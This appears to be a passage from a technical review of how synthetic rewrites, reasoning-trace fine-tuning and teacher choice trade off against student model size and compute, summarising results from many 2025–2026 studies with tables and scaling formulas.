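On general text, the 21.9B model trained with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model trained on natural text alone already beat the rewriter on six sources, and rewriting accounts for only the other four. The model trained with rewrites was also about 13 times the size of the rewriter. In addition, the rewriter is instruction-tuned and predicts ordinary text less well than its base model. The model trained with rewrites had a lower loss than that base model on only three sources.

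The result shows that a student can reach a lower loss than its rewriter. The student also learns from the natural text, and a larger student can learn more from both the natural and the rewritten text. On mathematics and code, where students depended most on the rewriter, none reached a lower loss than the rewriter did.

### Rewriting when natural text is scarce

In the second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues removed most of the outside help. They fixed the natural text at 5 billion tokens and trained students of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each student's rewriter was the same size as the student and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens in a single pass. To teach the rewriter to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These rewrites totaled only 7 million tokens, enough to teach the four formats but with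 little room for new mathematics.

They expressed the compute budget as W, the number of passes over the natural text that it would pay for, and the cost of generation came out of the same budget. Because rewriting costs compute, a run with more rewrites trains on fewer tokens:

D = 3TW/(3 + 2R)

With W = 24 and no rewrites, the student makes 24 passes over the natural text, a total of 120 billion tokens. With 71% rewrites, it trains on 81 billion tokens, 58 billion of them fresh rewrites, and makes fewer than five passes over the natural text.

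For the 3B student, the best fraction of rewrites among those tested rose from 13% at W = 3 to 71% at W = 24. At the largest budget, the run on natural text alone overfitted badly and ended at 1.512 bits per byte on Paloma. Its best earlier checkpoint had a loss of 1.241, still worse than the mix with 71% rewrites, which reached about 1.165. On mathematics and code, at least one mixture with rewrites beat natural text alone at every budget, but on question answering, natural text alone was better up to W = 6.

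This is the best evidence that rewriting adds something beyond a stronger model's knowledge, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The researchers tuned their training settings on a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens, not for many passes over the same text. Stronger regularization might have made repetition less harmful.

At nearly equal total compute, the 3B student had a lower Paloma loss than the 1B student in 17 of 18 matched pairs. The average gap was 0.031 bits per byte at the smallest budget and 0.088 at the largest. The 3B student also had a larger rewriter, so Roberts and colleagues gave the 1B student rewrites from the 3B model. Those rewrites closed at most 22% of the gap at each budget's best mixture. Most of the advantage therefore came from the size of the student when natural text was scarce, even with rewriting available.

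Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, also found that training on rewritten text works better than repeating the original. They gave models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters a tenth of their compute-optimal data. They used reinforcement learning to train an existing 1B model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering what the student model had not yet learned. Their method gave the benefit of 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as repetition did. They tested common sense, language understanding and knowledge, so the study supports the general point but not the claim about mathematics.

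### Laws that treat synthetic text as free

Three other scaling laws don't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text. They apply to a developer who already has the text or can spread that compute over many models.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed unfiltered web text with text that a 7B model had rewritten, either in a polished encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. When rewrites made up about a third of the mix and the data budget was large, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone. Training only on rewrites was no better than training only on web text. The best share of encyclopedic rewrites was about 30% at every scale, while the best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% to 30% as models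 and datasets grew.

That fall does not contradict the rising fractions that Roberts and colleagues found, because those rise only as the relative cost of generation drops. The similar figures of 30% and 32% may well be a coincidence, because Kang and colleagues started from much dirtier text and their test text excluded mathematics and code, where rewriting helped most in the later study.

Kang and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training data separately. As a 1B model was trained on more tokens, a mix with two-thirds rewrites became slightly better than a mix with one-third. When training was fixed at 50 billion tokens, the two-thirds mix became slightly worse than the other as the model grew. The differences were small and partly extrapolated, but they suggest that a high share of rewrites suits a small model with a long training run better than a large model with a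 short one. Rewrites from an 8B Llama model were better than those from a 3B one, but rewrites from a 70B model were no better than the 8B model's.

Qin and colleagues studied mathematics directly, with accuracy as the measure. They extracted concepts from about 520,000 mathematical web documents, recombined them into new questions, and had a model write answers. They then fine-tuned existing Llama models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. On the MATH competition problems, the 3B model reached 60.0% and the 8B model 71.3%. The error followed

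L(D) = B/(K + D^b) + E

where K represents what the model had already learned in pretraining. Extrapolating, they predict that gains diminish after about 300 billion synthetic tokens, and that the 8B model needs about 1 trillion tokens to approach its best performance and the 3B model about 4 trillion.

| Synthetic tokens | 3B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
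| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

In the rows of the table closest to the scale of the experiments, the larger model needs much less data. The 8B model is predicted to reach 73% with 10 billion tokens. Interpolation between the rows suggests that the 3B model needs roughly 35 to 40 billion, which takes about 1.4 times the training compute and almost four times as much generated text. But the plateau at 300 billion tokens is about 67 times the size of the largest experiment. At larger token counts, the formula also predicts that the 3B model overtakes the 8B model, which is hard to believe when the two learn from the same text. It is safer to treat the exact plateau as unknown.

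*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives the most pessimistic forecast, concluding that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Its law replaces D in the data term with D + h·D′, where D′ is the number of rewritten or repeated tokens and h, between 0 and 1, is the value of each relative to a fresh token. However large D′ becomes, h·D′ cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the natural text. With 20 natural tokens per parameter, the published constants put that multiple at about 18 for rewrites with a 50M model, 0.7 with a 600M model and 0.03 with a 7B model. A 7B model would therefore gain no more from unlimited rewriting than from 3% more natural text.

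No model in that study was larger than 600 million parameters. The 21.9B run, in which 32% rewrites lowered Paloma loss from 1.061 to 0.983, is evidence against the law at larger sizes, but it is not a direct test. The law describes adding rewrites to a fixed corpus, whereas the 21.9B run had ample natural text and replaced some of it with rewrites. The paper also states the limit inconsistently. In one place it says rewriting fails for models above 7B or for large data budgets, and in another it says rewriting fails only when both conditions hold. The 21.9B run had a small data budget for its size, so it does not test the second version.

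A more fundamental difference is the test text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measured loss on held-out documents from the same corpus as the training text. By the reasoning behind E(R), no rewrite can improve predictions of such documents more than additional original text would, hence the limit h ≤ 1. Mathematics and code benchmarks differ greatly from web pages, and a rewritten token can improve results on them more than a natural one. The forecast may therefore be wrong for reasoning even if it holds for predicting more of the same web text.

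### How data quality changes the best split

Researchers disagree about whether improving training text, by rewriting or other means, changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 23 versions of a web corpus, prepared by filtering, removing duplicates or rewriting. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each version. The exponents a and b changed along with the coefficients, so the size of the change in the best split between parameters and tokens depended on the budget. The best ratio varied by orders of magnitude between versions, and the best mix of natural and synthetic text also depended on scale.

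Other work points to much smaller effects. The ratio of 10 to 12 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* hardly depended on the filter and showed no clear trend with compute. Roberts and colleagues found that the rewrite fraction had almost no effect. Part of the wide variation Ardalani and colleagues report may come from the fitting. In their results, each coefficient rises and falls with its exponent, which often means that the data cannot determine the two separately. Small errors in the exponents become large errors in the ratio when the law is extended to bigger budgets.

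The choice of corpus can still matter. The laws that Roberts and colleagues fitted to FineWeb-Edu and DCLM give nearly the same ratio at 10^19 operations, about 5 tokens per parameter. At 10^22 operations, they give 22B parameters and 74 billion tokens for FineWeb-Edu (about 3 tokens per parameter), but 13B parameters and 126 billion tokens for DCLM (about 10). The training settings differed slightly, and the estimates at the larger budget rest on very few runs. But a threefold difference is more plausible than a hundredfold one, and on these numbers the best model for DCLM, the better corpus, is smaller and trained on more text.

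### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality in models trained on the output of earlier models. Rare words and ideas become rarer with each generation, until the generated text covers only the most typical cases. According to Kang and colleagues, later theoretical work and small experiments suggested that even one round of training on data with as little as 1% synthetic text could do harm.

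Their own single-round experiments support this only for some kinds of text. Training on rewrites of real documents caused no such decline. Models trained only on textbook chapters that a language model had written from keywords or outlines had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text, especially with little data. A mix with one third textbook text was also worse than web text at first, but became better after about 20 billion tokens. The danger is therefore greatest when models write without a source document, when synthetic text replaces natural text entirely, or when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output.

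Few pretraining experiments have tested several generations at realistic scale. Yu and Xiong came closest. They updated their rewriter as the student learned, generated new text over about three rounds, and found that the synthetic text kept the variety of the original corpus. The rewriter worked from the original human documents in every round, not from its earlier rewrites, which probably kept errors from building up.

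## Fine-tuning on worked solutions: more examples or a larger student

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on problems with complete solutions. If a stronger model writes the solutions, it is also a form of distillation. Fine-tuning takes thousands to millions of examples, far less text than the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run, so a developer with a small budget can afford it. Developers usually start with an open model that someone else has pretrained, which makes a larger student (the model being fine-tuned) much easier to get than it was in the earlier comparisons.

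Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They took mathematics questions with known answers from a public collection and had Qwen3-32B write several solutions to each. A program checked the final answers, and they discarded the solutions with wrong ones. This left 20,480 examples, each with a long reasoning trace followed by a short write-up. The student trained on these as it would on any text, except that the loss counted only the solution tokens.

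Filtering out solutions with wrong final answers may matter less than it seems. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model, on either correct or incorrect solutions from the same teacher. After 16 passes over the data, the student trained on incorrect solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 23.4% for the student trained on correct ones. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, it scored higher on the 2024 paper (40.0% against 37.3%) but lower on the 2025 paper (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suggest that the teacher's failures came from harder problems, so filtering out errors also removes difficult material.

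### Problems, solutions and tokens

"More data" can mean more distinct problems (P), more solutions to each problem (S) or more tokens in each solution (T). With E passes over the set, the number of training tokens is

D = P·S·T·E

ignoring the questions. Doubling any of the four factors takes the same extra compute, but the effects on the student are quite different.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of problems (P) and the number of solutions per problem (S). They built seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and trained a 7B mathematics model on each. Increasing either number improved results in mathematics and code, but adding problems helped more. This is plausible because a new problem can introduce a new topic, while another solution only shows a different way to solve a problem already in the data. New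 solutions are easier to get, though, because the developer only has to run the teacher again.

Ren and colleagues tested the effect of exploratory working (the "trace") by deleting it from their examples and keeping the write-ups. Qwen3-14B's base model scored 14.7% on AIME 2024. Training raised this to 66.0% with the traces but only 17.0% without them. Even training on traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the score to 41.7%. The student therefore seems to learn a way of working (trying something, checking it, backtracking) that is partly independent of the mathematics in the examples.

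Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. The best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for stronger models. Traces can also cause problems outside mathematics. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on traces weakened refusals of harmful requests far more than training on the write-ups alone did, apparently because the students learned to reason their way into answering.

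### Reasoning traces against a larger student

Traces are long, so the compute used to train on them could instead train a larger student on short answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Scale or Reason?*. They ran their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on each prompt with its reasoning mode on and off, which produced an answer with a trace and a short answer. The traces made the outputs 5 to 20 times longer. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one kind of answer or the other, in a single pass over 1.3 million general-purpose examples.

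The evaluation used 18 benchmarks, which they divided by subject and by whether the question was open-ended or multiple-choice. Three other language models judged the final answers. These are average scores for two of the groups:

| Student | Open-ended mathematics, short answers | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple-choice, short answers | General multiple-choice, traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
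| 0.5B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| 1.5B | 24.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| 3B | 39.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 7B | 45.0% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 14B | 53.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

At equal size, traces usually won. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student with traces even scored slightly higher than a 14B student without them.

At equal training compute, a larger student trained on short answers usually scored higher than a smaller one trained on traces. The 7B student with short answers did about as well on open-ended mathematics as the 1.5B student with traces, which took 1.6 times as much compute. On general multiple-choice questions, it did about as well as the 3B student with traces, which took five times as much. These figures imply that training a given student on traces took roughly 7 to 12 times as much compute as training it on short answers. The 3B student with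 traces that slightly outscored the 14B student with short answers therefore used about 1.6 to 2.5 times as much compute.

The results are less clear for students of 7B and above. Boizard and colleagues write in one place that no student with traces matched a short-answer student of equal training compute at any size they tested, but in another that traces do better on open-ended tasks from 7B upward. Their experiment cannot fully settle this, because the largest short-answer student they trained had 14 billion parameters. If traces multiply compute by 7 to 12, a short-answer student would need about 50 to 80 billion parameters to match the training compute of the 7B student with traces, so the comparison depends on extending the short-answer curve well past its last point.

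A rough extrapolation suggests that training on traces and using a larger student are nearly tied at equal compute. Between 3B and 14B, each doubling of size added about 6 points on open-ended mathematics for students trained on short answers. At that rate, a student would need about 58 billion parameters to match the 66.3% that the 7B student reached with traces. That size is within the range where the two options use equal compute. For small students, where no extrapolation is needed, the larger model trained on short answers is clearly better.

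#### Which costs the comparison includes

Boizard and colleagues count only the student's own operations, in training and in answering questions. They leave out the teacher's operations in generating the traces, which also grow with the length of the output. The teacher uses 22 billion parameters per token, so generating a token takes about 44 billion operations, slightly more than training a 7B student on it. If we include the teacher's operations, the compute used for a 7B student with traces could instead train a short-answer student with 100 to 160 billion parameters, about twice as many as when we leave them out. Counting the teacher's operations therefore strengthens the case for a larger student, unless the developer can download existing traces.

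The accounting also leaves out pretraining, and including it would strengthen the case for more traces. Pretraining a 14B base model takes much more compute than pretraining a 3B one, and the difference is far larger than the compute used for fine-tuning. The result is useful to someone choosing among free base models of different sizes, but it doesn't show that a developer who has to pay for pretraining should prefer the larger model.

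#### When traces are worth their length

Boizard and colleagues added one open-ended and one multiple-choice benchmark in each of law, code and physics to separate the effect of a question's format from that of its subject. Traces were again competitive on the open-ended benchmarks and inefficient on the multiple-choice ones. Each subject had only one benchmark of each kind, so differences in difficulty could explain part of this result. Also, the open-ended code task was to summarise a program, which is quite different from writing one.

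Traces helped small students least and sometimes lowered their scores. In a second set of runs, on 300,000 mathematics examples, traces lowered the 0.5B student's score on open-ended mathematics from 14.5% to 9.2% but raised the 14B student's from 66.3% to 81.3%. At every size, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. Small students often followed dead ends or restated the problem, so they used a lot of computation on wrong answers.

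The choice of problems also mattered. The 14B student scored 66.3% after training only on short mathematical answers, the same score as the 7B student trained on 1.3 million general examples with traces. A developer who mainly cares about mathematics may therefore gain as much from relevant problems and a larger student as from traces, with far less training text.

Training on a mixture of short answers and traces can keep much of the benefit of traces with less compute. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on short answers first and traces afterwards, using traces for 25% of the examples captured most of the gain on open-ended mathematics. If a trace takes 7 to 12 times the compute of a short answer, that schedule takes about a third of the compute of training on traces alone, and a 50% share takes a little over half. When they shuffled the two kinds together instead, students trained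 on 25% to 50% traces improved at mathematics and still gave short answers. Above 50%, the students wrote long traces for everything.

### How far more examples help

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, kept the student fixed and increased the number of examples. They drew questions at random from a collection of 2.8 million, covering many subjects, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the traces. The students were instruction-tuned Llama models:

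| Examples | 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 8B, MATH-500 | 70B, GPQA-Diamond | 70B, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.0% | 49.1% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% | 63.5% | 86.3% |
| 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 87.4% |
| 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 88.5% |
| 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% | – | – |

The 8B student and a 7B Qwen student were both still improving at 500,000 examples. The 70B student also improved each time the number of examples increased, but only by about one point on MATH-500 for each tenfold increase, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

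In the table, the 8B student made 8 passes over 500,000 examples and the 70B student made 10 passes over 1,000, so the smaller student used about 46 times as much fine-tuning compute if the traces were equally long. It still scored about 15 points lower on GPQA-Diamond and 14 lower on MATH-500. Here too, most of the larger model's advantage came from pretraining that someone else had paid for. The 70B model was also a later Llama release, so the two models differ in more than size.

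The number of examples is a poor guide to a student's score unless one also knows what they contain. With 10,000 examples from another public collection, OpenThoughts3, the same 8B student scored 72.3% on MATH-500, the same as with 500,000 random examples from NaturalThoughts. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored only 33.9% with the OpenThoughts3 examples, against 48.3% with the NaturalThoughts examples. Li and colleagues say that most NaturalThoughts questions do not resemble those in mathematics tests. Selecting NaturalThoughts examples that showed a variety of reasoning strategies raised the MATH-500 score at 500,000 examples from 72.3% to 75.4%.

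A developer who runs out of problems can have a model invent more. In *CogAtom*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) broke about 9,400 existing problems into their component ideas and had a language model combine those ideas into new problems. They trained a 7B mathematics model on sets of 300,000 to 1.6 million new problems, making two passes over each set. As the sets grew, the model's AIME score rose steadily from 27% to 33% and its MATH score from 87.2% to 90.6%. On AMC, an easier competition, its score peaked at 70.1% with 1 million problems and fell to 64.2% with 1.6 million. Six points on AIME is about two problems on a 30-problem exam, so these results are weak evidence about the rate of improvement, but they do suggest that the gains were small for a fivefold increase in data.

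### Hard examples and strong students

Harder examples help only if the student can learn from them. In *MathSmith*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write very hard problems from randomly chosen mathematical concepts. They rewarded it when a teacher model needed a long reasoning trace to solve the problem and when most of the teacher's attempts agreed on an answer. They used agreement as a proxy for correctness because invented problems have no answer key.

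They then trained Qwen3 students of several sizes on 50,000 of these problems and compared them with students trained on the same number from existing datasets. The same teacher generated all the solutions, so the problems were the main difference. On an Olympiad benchmark, training on the hard problems gave slightly worse results for the 1.7B and 4B students and better results for the larger ones. For the 8B student, the advantage of the hard problems grew as the set expanded from 50,000 to 200,000. The value of extra data thus depended on the student's size, so a single rule for how much data can substitute for a larger model may not apply to all students.

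Ren and colleagues found something similar with ordinary problems. They trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on the same 20,480 traces. The 14B model improved across mathematics, code and science, while the 1.7B model barely improved or got worse, and kept writing very long answers. They suggest that weak students imitate the style of careful reasoning without learning the procedures that make it work.

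But a student's strength depends on more than its parameter count. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model, went from 1.7% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 with these traces, while Qwen3-8B went from 12.0% to 47.7%. The smaller model gained more than twice as much, presumably because it had learned more mathematics in pretraining. A better-pretrained 8B model can be a better choice of student than a larger one.

### Small sets and repeated passes

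Two well-known datasets from early 2025, LIMO with 817 carefully chosen examples and s1K with 1,000, were each reported to improve mathematics results greatly, which suggested that fine-tuning needs very little data. When Li and colleagues retrained their 8B student on each, it scored 56.5% on MATH-500 with LIMO and 59.4% with s1K, compared with 57.8% with 1,000 random examples from NaturalThoughts. On this evidence, careful selection added little over a random draw from a good source. A thousand examples do help a lot, but more data helped further. The first thousand gave the 8B student 8.7 of its 23.2 points of improvement on MATH-500, and the next 499,000 gave the rest.

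Kopiczko and colleagues presented a more surprising case for small sets. They fixed training at 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied how many of those examples were distinct. At one extreme, the student saw 51,200 traces once each. At the other, it saw 400 traces 128 times each. These are average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

| Distinct examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
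| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled the scores. The researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit the single-pass run, so poor tuning of that run probably doesn't explain the difference. Gains stopped once the student could predict nearly every token of its training traces, which the 4B model did after fewer passes than the others. By then, its loss on unseen traces had risen. In pretraining, that would be a reason to stop, but here accuracy on new problems rose at the same time. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the traces mostly bring out abilities the model already has, but leave the cause as an open problem.

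Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. After one pass, they finished within the 30,000-token limit only 24% of the time, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. If those rates apply to the Olmo3-7B runs in the table, about 70% of the finished answers were correct after one pass and about 44% after 32. The problems the single-pass model finished were probably easier, so its higher accuracy on them doesn't mean it reasoned better. But the comparison does suggest that the table overstates how much repetition improved reasoning.

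Ren and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-14B. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 48.0%, using the same compute and number of updates. They also ran eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times as large to keep the number of updates the same. This run reached 66.0% but used eight times the compute.

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what each one held fixed:

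| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boizard and colleagues | Tokens per solution | Student size, prompts, one pass | Rose about 7 to 12 times |
| Li and colleagues | Examples, from 1,000 to 500,000 | Student, roughly the number of passes | Rose about 400 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Examples, from 300,000 to 1.6 million | Student, two passes | Rose about 5 times |
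| Kopiczko and colleagues | Passes up, distinct examples down | Student, number of updates, batch size | Stayed about the same |

Kopiczko and colleagues' results show that more examples can help at a fixed number of passes, and that more passes can help at a fixed budget. With 16 passes and traces from an 8B teacher, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from a 0.6B teacher, the same increase made almost no difference, so the value of more examples also depends on the teacher. These results contradict only the strong form of "less is more", which holds that examples beyond the first thousand or so add little.

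It makes sense for a developer with a fixed budget to start with a set small enough to repeat until the student has nearly memorised it, and to add examples when more compute is available. Repetition also helped with Liu and colleagues' much larger sets, where scores rose until about the fifth pass.

These findings also matter for the comparison in *Scale or Reason?*, where every student was trained for a single pass over the data. Ren and colleagues found that long traces are harder to learn than short answers, and that scores outside mathematics often fell early in training before recovering. One pass over 1.3 million examples may have been enough training to get past this early drop. If it was not, several passes over a smaller set of traces would have raised the small students' scores for the same compute and reduced the lead of the larger students trained on short answers.

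## Why a stronger teacher does not always give a better student

A developer who can't afford a larger student can use a stronger teacher instead. A stronger teacher helps up to a point that depends on the student's size and how long it trains. Beyond that point, it adds nothing or makes the student worse.

### The distillation law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this limit in pretraining. Their students read ordinary web text and learned to match the probabilities that a teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The student's loss on unseen text, L_S, followed

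L_S = L_T + M·(A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^g

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. The constants are specific to distillation. The multiplier M depends on the teacher:

M = L_T^(−c₀)·(1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are fitted constants.

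The first term in the law is the teacher's loss, L_T, and the second measures how far the student falls short of matching the teacher. As the teacher improves, the first term falls but the second rises, because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to match. Differentiating the formula shows that a 1% fall in L_T raises the second term by between c₀% and (c₀ + c₁)%. The student's loss is lowest at the teacher strength where the changes in the two terms cancel, and any stronger teacher increases it.

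Busbridge and colleagues call this mismatch the capacity gap. Training the student on more tokens shrinks the second term, so the gap depends on the student's training as well as its size. The teacher affects the student only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a larger one with the same loss. In 2023, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student. Busbridge and colleagues show that a fixed ratio is a special case that holds when every teacher is compute-optimal.

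The teacher also uses compute. With the usual approximations, the total is

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

for a teacher with N_T parameters that trained on D_T tokens. The middle term is the compute the teacher uses to produce its probabilities. If the teacher is three times the student's size, that term equals the compute for training the student, which could instead have trained on twice as many tokens without a teacher.

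When the compute budget included training the teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss. Even when the teacher's compute wasn't counted, distillation was better only up to a certain amount of student compute, which was larger for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training did at least as well. A teacher can therefore help a student reach a low loss sooner, but it doesn't change the lowest loss a student of that size can reach.

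### Eleven teachers and five students

The distillation law describes loss on web text for students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but reasoning students more often train on solutions the teacher has written. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 teachers with 5 students. Each teacher wrote a reasoning trace for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained on one teacher's traces at a time. The researchers repeated this with three sets of traces and averaged the results. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for five of the teachers.

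| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 71.8% | 22.0% | 45.0% | 53.4% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 40.7% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
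| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 33.3% |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the 235B model for every student. It also beat the 671B model by 3 to 5 points for the three smallest Qwen students, but the two were about equal for the 14B student. Across all 11 teachers, the students' results had almost no correlation with the teacher's parameter count (0.01 on average) and only a weak correlation with the teacher's own score (0.23).

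Similarity between models explains some of this. Four of the five students are Qwen models, and so are the two best teachers in the table. The gpt-oss teachers, whose style differs most from the students', gave poor results despite their own high scores. But model family doesn't explain the weak results of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which wrote the longest traces of the six teachers that Yang and colleagues compared on length. The training sets were also small, and the distillation law suggests that a student that trained for longer might have learned more from the stronger teachers.

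#### Measuring how well a trace suits a student

Yang and colleagues suggest that a useful trace should be new to the student but not alien to it. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, uses two numbers for each token in the trace. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the token. Rank is the token's place in the student's list of candidates, with the most likely token ranked first. The ratio for a whole trace is

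RSR = (sum of ranks, each capped at 100) / (sum of surprisals)

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 90% and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, which is high because the student already expects it. A token with a probability of 0.1% and rank 60 has a similar ratio, 8.7, because it is far from anything the student would write. A token with a probability of 5% and rank 3 has a ratio of only 1.0. The student would not usually choose it, but considers it one of the best alternatives.

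The correlation between this ratio and the students' results averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. Measuring the ratio on 200 traces per teacher worked as well as using all 5,000, so a developer can screen teachers with a small sample from each. The correlation of 0.86 may be somewhat too high, since lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 reduced it to 0.70. All the traces were also about mathematics.

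### Small students and difficult solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had earlier found that the best teacher depends on the student's size. They trained Qwen2.5 students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One comparison set long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview against short solutions from an ordinary 32B model. The other set solutions from a 72B model against solutions from a 3B one. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

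| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students with 3B parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. The weaker teacher was better only for the two smallest students. The differences near the crossover could be due to chance. Two AIME problems account for about 40% of the 3B student's advantage with short solutions.

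Training the 3B student on one long trace for every four short solutions raised its score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. Small students that specialised in mathematics also had less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size. Small students may therefore struggle with long traces partly because they lack mathematical knowledge, not only because they lack capacity.

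In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) used the same data and settings as this experiment but also tested the students before any training. In most cases, training on the teacher's solutions lowered the student's score, so the original comparison mostly showed which teacher's solutions did less harm. That comparison also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems.

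They then ran a new comparison on 15 logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Training now helped on most tasks. Among the tasks where it helped, 8 of 11 showed signs of a capacity gap when they compared 14B and 72B teachers, but only 2 of 10 did when they compared short and long solutions. On tasks where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students were as good as the other teacher's or better at every size.

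The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from the number of examples. On the two tasks where it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, most of its lead disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both students the same number. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the count of tasks is rough. But the study shows that a mismatch can exist without being the main factor in which teacher is best.

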